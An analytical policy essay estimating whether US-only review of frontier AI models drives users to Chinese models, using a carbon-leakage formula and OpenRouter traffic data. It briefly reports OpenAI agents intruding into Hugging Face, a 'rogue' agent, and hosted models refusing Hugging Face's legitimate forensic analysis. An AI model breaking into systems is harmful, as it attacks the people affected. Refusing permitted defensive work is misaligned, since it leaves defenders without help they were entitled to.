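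The claim of harm still holds if defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do. That is plausible, since a hospital's security team needs permission to install new software and an intruder doesn't. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London described the result as an "asymmetric disadvantage" in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop in *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026) that he wasn't sure the impact on law-abiding defenders was worth "whatever small hiccup we cause for our adversaries". That is the right comparison, but he offered it as a doubt and had no measurements.

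The August review is better for defenders than the directive was, because it gives trusted partners early access. Cairncross said the aim was to get the technology to defenders "as quickly and at scale as possible" (CyberScoop, 2026). Defenders who aren't trusted partners still have to wait for the public release.

### Less careful developers set the pace

Politicians have used this claim more than any other. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance's 2025 warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws said that without it the country would lose the race to China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar argument in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He also said there was very little evidence of the catastrophe regulators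 feared, though he conceded that Mythos was as powerful as a cyber weapon.

For regulating only American developers to make AI less safe overall, four things must be true. The rule must slow American developers noticeably, other developers must not slow down with them, those who gain ground must be less careful, and the resulting danger must outweigh the accidents and misuse that the rule prevents. Many people who make this argument defend only the first point. Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls push users towards China, but even they call it a fallacy that regulation at home would give China the lead.

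The two authors do describe one way the June directive could have slowed American research. It barred foreign nationals from the restricted models, and up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, though some will have become citizens. The August review has no such bar, but it does limit employees' access while officials test a model.

Restrictions can also speed up a rival's research. Stout cites a study which found that a 2007 American rule on exports to China reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but that affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. That rule denied goods to Chinese companies, however, while testing an American model before release denies them little more than a few weeks of using it or copying from it.

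The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, an editorial from early July, warns of a danger that would exist even without foreign rivals. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and society would face the effects of all those models at once when they were eventually released. The present review's 30-day limit makes this unlikely, but a series of open-ended bans could cause it.

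### Opponents of review and opponents of the gap

Some of these critics would object to any government review. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that government chokepoints expand and invite political capture. Extending the same review to Chinese models would expand the government role it objects to.

Others object only to the gap in coverage. An article in Just Security, quoting Anthropic, supports testing "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants such reviews to be mandatory, and The Straits Times called the August exemption a setback for him.

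Many critics take a position in between. The Economist wrote that "now that America has started licensing AI releases, it is unlikely to stop". It called a permanent block unworkable because Chinese laboratories would catch up within about a year, but it wants a formal evaluation before release, possibly run by an industry body under government supervision. Stamos and his co-signatories asked for an open rule-making process and time to fix problems, according to Defense One (2026).

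Stout says policymakers are regulating the wrong thing with export controls and bans on open-weight models. He thinks the companies that sell access to models can stop abuse most cheaply, because they see the accounts, payments and patterns of use. "Secure the door before banning the key," he writes. But these companies are largely American developers, so his argument gives some support to oversight that starts with them.

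### Commercial interests

The leading closed developers compete with cheaper Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict those models, although OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open weights. In October, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised businesses to prefer Western models for cybersecurity. An expert quoted in Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) attributed her remarks partly to competitive pressure, though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in the dispute. Domestic rules can also benefit a company that can afford to comply with them. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's support for California's SB 53 might help it keep its lead by hindering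 competitors.

The other side also has money at stake. The Decoder notes that most of the large companies behind the open letter have business interests in open models, which Microsoft and Google sell through their own services. Clément Delangue, who told CNBC that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails", runs Hugging Face, a platform for distributing open models. His remark reached a wider audience through *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), an ECNS article published by a Chinese state news agency.

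OpenAI's public position has changed considerably. In September 2026, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety rules covering the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable models. He added that such rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". American officials could still enforce those rules more easily against OpenAI than against a laboratory in Beijing, which was Lehane's objection to the state laws in 2025.

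## How to calculate the net effect

Suppose a country makes its steelmakers pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. Their steel becomes more expensive, some customers buy from abroad, and foreign steelworks burn more coal. Economists call the increase in emissions abroad carbon leakage and usually express it as a percentage of the cut at home. If the country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions abroad rise by 27, leakage is 27% and the world emits 73 tonnes less. If leakage exceeds 100%, the policy raises world emissions.

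Regulating only American AI developers could increase harm from developers elsewhere, just as limiting carbon emissions in one country can raise emissions in others. Economists have studied this effect, called carbon leakage, for decades, so it is a useful guide to how often such increases cancel out the benefits of one-sided rules.

### What happened with carbon

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that make companies hold tradable permits for their emissions. Across 25 modelling studies, predicted leakage ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. A negative rate means emissions also fell outside the scheme, for instance because cleaner technology spread. By these estimates, every scheme lowered world emissions despite leakage, although one study noted that total leakage could exceed 100% if it included extra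 American coal exports and gas production.

Studies of what companies actually did found less movement of goods. Chen and colleagues pooled three of them and found no statistically significant effect on international trade, perhaps because many covered years when the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits. But companies subject to the schemes did invest more in places without them. China's pilot schemes had this effect at an average price of only about $5 a tonne, so a light rule doesn't guarantee low leakage.

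An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The median was about 3%, but the average was 14% because leakage was much higher in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals.

Leakage falls considerably when a climate policy covers more of the world's emissions. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of world emissions lowered leakage by nearly five percentage points. One study estimated leakage from European climate policy at 28%, falling to 3% if China joined.

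### Where the comparison fails

Users can leave a reviewed AI model much faster than a steelmaker can escape a carbon price by building a plant abroad, which takes years. They can download another model the same afternoon, and the extra copy of the weights costs almost nothing.

Developers are much less mobile than their users. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) coins the term "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid the cost of rules. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could stop them by using export controls to keep their chips in the country and other laws to block payments. The firmest evidence of carbon leakage is in investment, whereas most AI leakage would probably come from users switching models.

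Governments also have fewer ways to stop AI leakage than carbon leakage. A country can charge a tariff on the carbon in imported steel, which cuts leakage by about eight percentage points in the economic models Chen and colleagues reviewed. Customs officers can't charge a tariff on an AI model file that people have already copied. Even if a government dropped a rule that had driven users away, those users might keep the AI models they had switched to.

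The largest difference between carbon and AI is that AI has no common unit of harm, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power because cloud companies already meter it, but he concedes that "compute is not harm". One person who uses a model for burglary can do more damage than millions who use it for homework.

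Records of misuse show how much a few people can do with AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China, who ran groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, a tiny number for a service of its size. These records include only misuse the company caught, and it chose the most notable cases to publish, so they don't show what share of all harm such users cause.

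### A test for one group of users

For a group of people who use American models, let *a* be the harm they do per unit of use without the oversight, *b* the harm per unit on the same models with it, and *c* the harm per unit when they use outside models. The unit could be an hour or a thousand requests, as long as it is the same for all three.

If oversight causes a share *L* of the group's use to move to outside models, the average harm per unit becomes

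(1 − *L*)*b* + *Lc*

Oversight helps if this is less than *a*. The expression equals *b* + *L*(*c* − *b*), so when *c* is greater than *a*, and *a* greater than *b*, oversight helps as long as

*L* < (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

The fraction on the right is the break-even leakage rate. Its numerator is the harm that oversight would prevent per unit if nobody left, and its denominator is the harm that each unit adds back by leaving.

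When *c* is between *b* and *a*, leakage reduces the gain but can't turn it into a loss, because an average of *b* and *c* can't exceed *a*. If *c* is lower than *b*, leakage adds to the gain.

Climate policy has produced examples of both situations. A carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States led companies to import electricity from gas plants outside the scheme. This moved some emissions outside the scheme, but Chen and colleagues explain that the switch could still reduce total emissions because gas is cleaner than coal.

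China banned Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete for newly issued coins, in 2021. The network pays out the same number of new coins however many machines compete, so a ban in one country makes mining more profitable everywhere else, and the machines are easy to ship. In *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) therefore expect most banned mining to reappear abroad, though several of them work for organisations that promote blockchain research. When nearly all use moves, harm ends up close to *c*. Fortune (2022) reports that each kilowatt-hour of Bitcoin mining produced 17% more carbon after the ban, because miners lost Chinese hydropower and many switched to dirty coal power in Kazakhstan.

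The result can depend on where the activity moves. Ibañez and colleagues cite a forecast, made before the Chinese ban, that global emissions would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining and rise by 4.4% if they went wherever mining was most profitable. For AI, *c* depends on whether people switch to one of OpenAI's open-weight models or to a Chinese model that refuses fewer requests.

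Three of the letters are easy to misread. *a* is the harm from the models American developers would have released without the review. They already test their models and add safeguards voluntarily, so only the harm the review prevents beyond that counts as its benefit. *c* has to reflect the people who switch, who may be far more dangerous than the average user of a Chinese model. *L* is a share of use, while carbon leakage compares one amount of emissions with another, so the 27% average for carbon can't be used in this formula.

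The formula also doesn't guarantee that *b* is lower than *a*. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which weak safety rules on only one part of the AI supply chain make the resulting AI less safe. If *b* were higher than *a*, oversight would do harm even if nobody left.

Passing the test means only that oversight is better than none. Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* simulated a Californian carbon market that exempted power plants in other states. That market achieved about a third of the emissions reductions of one that covered all the plants, at more than twice the cost per tonne.

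### Ordinary and malicious users

The calculation needs separate values for two groups of users, because a single value would hide the most important differences between them. Many people lack the skill or motive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, while highly motivated malicious users may well do it, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

The following examples use invented numbers. Each group's harm is measured relative to its own level before oversight, which is set at 10, so a 10 may represent much more damage for the malicious group than for the ordinary group.

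| Group | *a* | *b* | *c* | Break-even leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 10 | 6 | 14 | 4/8 = 50% |
| Malicious users | 10 | 2 | 14 | 8/12 = about 67% |

A larger share of malicious use than of ordinary use can move before oversight increases harm from that group, because oversight prevents more harm from the malicious users who stay. But malicious users also have more reason to leave. If 90% of their use moves, the harm they cause rises 28%, from 10 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 14 = 12.8. If only 5% of ordinary use moves, harm from ordinary users falls from 10 to 6.4.

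Whether total harm rises depends on how much of the original harm each group caused. If malicious users caused 80% of it, the combined index rises from 10 to about 11.5. If they caused 40%, the index falls to about 9. With these numbers, oversight increases total harm if malicious users caused more than about 56% of the original harm.

Someone looking only at total use could easily miss this. If malicious users make up one-thousandth of all use, overall leakage would be about 5.1%, far below either break-even rate, even if the harm had gone up. A survey of companies that switched to Chinese models is very weak evidence of whether malicious users switched too.

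The break-even rates also depend heavily on how much oversight reduces harm. If it lowered harm from ordinary users only from 10 to 9, it would stop reducing their total harm once 20% of their use had moved. A light review may drive few people away, but a smaller loss of users would be enough to cancel its benefit.

Some malicious users may give up instead of switching, perhaps because outside models aren't good enough for what they want to do. Suppose that of the 90% of malicious use that leaves American models, two-thirds moves to outside models and the rest stops. Harm is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 14 = 8.6, so oversight helps in this case. The capability of outside models therefore affects both how many malicious users switch and how much damage they do afterwards.

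The numbers are negative for people who use AI to repair software, because their work prevents harm. Suppose *a* is −10 for them and new safeguards block some of their requests, so *b* is −7. Oversight makes things worse for this group even if all of them stay. If they can switch to an outside model with a *c* of −9, leakage recovers part of the loss. Hugging Face did something like this when it turned to a Chinese model during the July attack.

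### Accidents and the pace of development

The formula covers harm from the use of released models. It leaves out accidents inside laboratories and the effects of faster or slower development. The full calculation is

net change in harm = change from use + change from laboratory accidents + change from pace

Oversight makes AI safer overall if the sum is negative. In the example where malicious users caused 80% of the harm, harm from use rose by about 1.5 points. Oversight could still lower total harm if it reduced harm from laboratory accidents by more than 1.5 points on the same scale and had no effect on pace.

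Leakage doesn't change the laboratory term, since laboratory accidents don't depend on customers. The danger may grow as developers hand more work to their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight. It calls for outside authorities to be told about internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds.

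The change from pace could be positive or negative, depending partly on whether other developers slow down too. Pace also changes the other quantities. While outside models lag, *c* may be low for a newly discovered kind of attack, and leakage does little damage. As those models catch up, *c* rises unless defenders have used the time to fix the weaknesses. A rule could therefore pass the test in its first six months and fail it a year later, so the calculation has to add up harm over the whole period.

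No one has measured all of these quantities, but each has some evidence that bears on it.

| Quantity | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | Tests of American models with and without the added safeguards, and records of misuse |
| *c* | Tests of what outside models can do and what they refuse, and the rules that China enforces on its developers |
| *L* | Changes in who uses which models after American restrictions |
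| Laboratory accidents | Incidents during training and testing, and whether outside scrutiny could have prevented them |
| Pace | The delays and costs that oversight adds, and the length of the capability lag |

Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. These models have strong safeguards, so the finding fits a low value of *b*. But Anthropic released them only partway through the period and can't report misuse it didn't detect. The finding also doesn't show how much of the protection came from government oversight.

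Even a count of people who switched to Chinese models may overstate how many stopped using American ones. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. If so, some people who appeared to have switched were still using an American model.

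## Whether users move to Chinese models

Nobody has published a measurement of the leakage rate for the August review. The closest thing to an experiment came in June 2026, when the export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks while most competing models remained available.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates:

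- On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.
- On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.
- On 26 June, the government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 again.
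- On 30 June, the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The withdrawal was abrupt. Anthropic said the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and it stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm. The error message directed him to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the directive didn't affect.

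A customer who lost Fable 5 could therefore switch to another American company's model, a Chinese model, or another Anthropic model such as Opus 4.8, which wouldn't count as leakage. The American alternatives were slightly more limited than usual because the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That should have pushed more customers towards Chinese models than losing Fable 5 alone would have.

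### What happened on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that routes developers' requests to whichever of hundreds of models they choose. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's daily data to compare companies' weekly shares of prompt tokens, the short pieces of text that make up what users send to a model. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension. Over the same fortnight, the share of GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

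Total traffic grew from 29 trillion to 32 trillion tokens in the meantime, so shares alone are misleading. Multiplying each share by the week's total gives these approximate amounts, in trillions of tokens:

| Company | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, launch and withdrawal | 23–29 June, withdrawn | Change from launch week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
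| Google | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Xiaomi | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | +0.7 |
| MiniMax | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Tencent | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

Anthropic's net loss of tokens was roughly a sixth of GLM's gain, so even if every lost token had gone to GLM, most of GLM's growth would have come from somewhere else. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost more than twice as much as Anthropic. OpenAI gained more than Anthropic lost, so the customers who left Anthropic may have stayed with American models.

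The five Chinese companies in the table together had 67.6% of traffic in the launch week and 65.8% in the last week of June. GLM's rise seems to come mostly from traffic moving between Chinese models, plus new demand. Anthropic also handled more traffic in late June, without Fable 5, than in early June, before Fable 5 existed.

The comparison is less favourable to Anthropic if it allows for the growth of the market. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June instead of 5.6 trillion, a shortfall of 15%. If the suspension caused all of the shortfall, and all of that work went to outside models, the leakage rate for Anthropic's business as a whole was about 15%. Both assumptions favour the case made by critics of regulation. But some Fable 5 users may have gone to GLM while other customers sent more work to Opus, and the net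 total would not show this. The rate among Fable 5's own users could therefore have been much higher.

These figures come from one blog post, and some are incomplete. The zero for GLM is wrong, because the post's appendix gives an older model, GLM-5.1, about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The weekly figures seem to count only its successor, GLM-5.2. With both models included, Z.ai's weekly traffic rose from about 0.4 trillion to 2.3 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's loss was still only a sixth to a fifth of that increase. The eight companies' shares also add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, leaving almost nothing for Moonshot, Alibaba or xAI, so the post probably omits some traffic.

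Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported on 16 June that the previous week's four most-used models on OpenRouter came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. That fits those companies' large shares in the blog post, but doesn't confirm the exact numbers.

### The launch of GLM-5.2

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 just after the directive and published its weights on 16 June (17 June according to the blog post's appendix). The directive and the release came within four days of each other, and either could have led developers to move to Z.ai.

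The daily figures help to separate the effect of the suspension from that of GLM-5.2's release. On 13, 14 and 15 June, the first three full days without Fable 5, GLM traffic was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens. That was below its usual level, and the weekend can't explain the whole drop because 15 June was a Monday. Traffic then jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June and 600 billion on 17 June. If developers had been looking for any Chinese substitute, some of them should have switched to Z.ai's older models before GLM-5.2 was available. The suspension may still have made them keener to try GLM-5.2 once it was released, particularly given how Z.ai advertised it.

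Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier economic study of OpenRouter, found that new models gain users quickly and that their use settles within weeks. GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, reaching roughly 300 billion tokens a day within about a week of launch and staying near that level for the rest of June. The study also found that some releases mainly take customers from competitors while others mainly attract new use, so a successful launch isn't evidence that any particular competitor lost customers.

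Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter before June, having overtaken American ones there in February, according to *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026). By Gordon's figures, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. This price difference gave many developers a strong reason to consider Chinese models, whatever the government did.

The directive was also much harsher than the August review. It came without notice and had no end date, whereas customers can keep using a developer's previous model during a review.

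For most businesses, though, the suspension was much like a review, because it delayed their access to a new model by 18 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days, and the research firm Forrester judged, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, that businesses hadn't had time to build much on it. The events of June therefore provide very little evidence of what would happen if the government withdrew a model that companies had relied on for a year.

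It is also weak evidence of lasting distrust. The blog post claims that the market has permanently changed, but its figures stop on 29 June, before Fable 5 came back. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria. Foreign customers have the most reason to do so, since the directive was aimed at them. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in the blog post, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would add GLM-5.2 without giving up the other models they use, and the traffic roughly fits this.

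### Who is missing from the OpenRouter figures

OpenRouter's users aren't representative of AI users as a whole. Software developers who sign up for a service for switching between models are more likely than most people to switch. Large companies often buy directly from an AI company or through a cloud provider, and people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps don't go through OpenRouter at all. In the figures above, OpenAI never had more than 4.5% of traffic, which is far too low as an estimate of its market share.

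Other measures show a much larger share for American models. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, counted visits to the websites of large language models and found that American models had about 93% of them in August 2025. This count leaves out use by companies that build models into their software, and it predates the surge of 2026. Still, the gap is too wide to treat OpenRouter as representative of all use.

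Counting tokens also favours models that do a lot of inexpensive work. Rogin and Frankel say in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that developers prefer Chinese open-weight models for large batches of tasks and for agents that call a model repeatedly. A company sorting millions of support tickets may use more tokens than a hospital making far more important decisions.

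Published summaries of OpenRouter's data disagree. Rogin and Frankel put the Chinese share at close to 60% in July. Cheng wrote the same month that Chinese models handled more than four times as many tokens as American ones. Both can be right only if at least a quarter of the traffic went to models from other countries, so the two figures probably measure different things.

OpenRouter's records don't include self-hosted use, which is the most important omission for safety. The records therefore probably miss many malicious users, and they probably overstate how readily ordinary users switch to Chinese models.

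### Why American companies use Chinese models

After a seven-month investigation, two Republican-led committees, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. They had collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They published their findings on 20 November in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

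The report cites OpenRouter data for August, when 60% of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure includes non-Chinese models, so the Chinese share was somewhat lower. Uren (2026), in a Lawfare column on the report, relays its warning that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because they leave out models that companies run themselves. A month earlier, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% for Chinese models alone among American companies, up from less than 10% a year before.

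The committees' three cases show what companies do with the models.

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb told CNBC that most of its AI work runs on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is limited.
- Anysphere released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and later disclosed that it had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.
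- DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It told the committees that it treats whatever the models produce as untrusted.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

All three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of proprietary models with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones, which it can train on its own data. According to the report, American models can be up to 30 times as expensive per token.

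That figure is the upper end of the range. OpenRouter's analysts put the prices of Chinese open models 60% to 90% below those of the leading American ones, according to Fortune (2026), which makes the American models two and a half to ten times as expensive. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses 16,000, so comparing their token prices exaggerates GLM's advantage by a factor of more than two and a half. A company that hosts a model itself also has to pay for the computers, and Uren notes that the report doesn't estimate this cost.

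The dates support the business reasons that Airbnb and Anysphere gave, although companies under congressional investigation would be expected to give such reasons and wouldn't admit to looking for weaker safeguards. Airbnb launched its customer service agent in 2025, and Anysphere released Composer 2 about three months before the directive, so both companies made their choices before the federal review existed. The binding American rules at the time were mainly state requirements for safety plans and disclosure, which an AI developer's customers would hardly have noticed.

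Chinese models went from under a tenth of American companies' OpenRouter traffic to more than half in the year to July 2026, before the August framework. Regulation therefore can't have caused most of this growth, though it might add to it from now on.

There are a few hints of how regulation could move users to Chinese models. In a July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee listed "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" among companies' reasons for using Chinese models. A company that saw Fable 5 become unavailable overnight has more reason to want an alternative. In an accompanying statement, the committees worried that Americans might have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. That wording covers both price and restrictions, but the three companies' stated reasons are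 much closer to price.

Some customers don't want frontier models. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find business leads, told Fortune (2026) that more than 90% of people "don't need" Mythos or Fable and want "something good enough". A review that delays the most capable American models by a month doesn't affect him, because he wasn't going to use them.

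Other users want open weights, regardless of which country the model comes from. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey of founders linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open ones too irregularly to plan around. The August framework exempts American open-weight models, so it does not worsen that shortage.

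Political risk can also drive companies away from Chinese models. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also has a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops its own Grok models.

### Studies of switching between models

Economists have begun to measure how users respond when the price or choice of models changes. None of their studies covers a government review, but the results give some idea of how easily users switch models.

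The most relevant study, *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that had to replace a model because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was shutting it down. Of 22,555 code changes, Kim could match 5,139 to an official shutdown. Only 8% of the migrations switched to another provider, although switching would often have been easy. Applications that simply send prompts to a model needed a median of six added lines of code to migrate, while those with a specially trained model needed nearly 700.

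A retirement is easier on customers than the June directive was, because the developer gives between two weeks' and a year's notice, usually has a newer model to offer, and gives customers no reason to fear another government order. Still, Fable 5's users also had another Anthropic model available, and Kim's result suggests that most people take the most readily available option. Even if all of the 8% had gone to Chinese models, leakage would have been well below the 20% and 50% break-even rates for ordinary users in the earlier invented examples.

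Users who switch tend to choose a similar model. Lisk (2026), in a student paper at New York University, divided OpenRouter's models into open and closed groups and estimated how a change in one model's price affects demand for another. Within a group, a 10% price rise for one of the ten largest models raised the use of another by about 1.3% on average. The effect across groups was much weaker. By this estimate, a customer who loses a closed American model is more likely to turn to another closed model than to an open Chinese one. The June figures fit this pattern, since OpenAI gained and GLM's rise coincided with losses at MiniMax and Tencent.

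Price alone doesn't seem to move many users. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service and found open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet open models stayed below 30% of all tokens, a finding from the paper that the blogger whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. If a 90% discount wasn't enough in 2025, something else must have changed by the summer of 2026, most likely quality. Gordon put DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of American models that had come out in February and March.

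*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens conducted with OpenRouter, distinguishes businesses with critical tasks, which will pay high prices for a model they trust, from hobbyists and developers with routine workloads, who choose cheap models. Many nearly free open models attract few users because developers don't find them reliable enough. The customers with the most important work are therefore probably the slowest to leave American models over a modest cost or delay.

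These estimates allow a rough calculation of leakage through price. Demirer and colleagues found a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 1% price rise reduces use by slightly more than 1%. If oversight added 2% to American developers' costs, as Scott Alexander guessed for training, and they passed all of it on, use would fall by a little over 2%. Even if all of that use moved to Chinese models, the leakage rate would be tiny. The elasticity estimate is preliminary, and customers may react more over several years. But if American-only oversight does drive many people away, higher prices are unlikely to be the main reason. Refusals, delays and the fear of losing access are more plausible.

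### When safeguards drive a user away

There is one well-documented case of an American company turning to a Chinese model because of a refusal. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered an intrusion that turned out to be by OpenAI's agents. It wanted AI to help work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried leading models on commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems.

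Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) reports that a model from a leading American company refused, and DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Government pressure may have contributed, because Anthropic added a stricter filter to Fable 5 to get the June controls lifted. But Anthropic had already made Fable 5's safeguards unusually broad before the directive. If Opus also refused to help Hugging Face, as DeepLearning.AI's account implies, the new filter can't be the whole explanation. A company worried about misuse might have blocked such requests without government involvement.

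Besides avoiding refusals, Hugging Face wanted to use an open-weight model so that it could keep stolen credentials on its own machines. It wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The move almost certainly reduced harm because the user was a defender. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack. An American open-weight model would work if it were good enough, but Uren thinks the existing ones are worse than their Chinese competitors. Security teams that follow the advice may well keep a Chinese model in reserve, even if they use American models for everything else.

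## How dangerous the Chinese models are

The harm a person does after switching to a Chinese model (*c* in the earlier formula) depends on what the model can do and what it refuses to do. Government testers and companies examined both in the second half of 2026. Nearly all of their tests concern hacking, and there is much less evidence on biology.

### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 can do

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that gained so much traffic in June and that Hugging Face used in July. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cyber tasks it was about four months behind, with ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

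CAISI makes such comparisons with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of many models on many tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points below the task's difficulty therefore solves it about once in eleven attempts.

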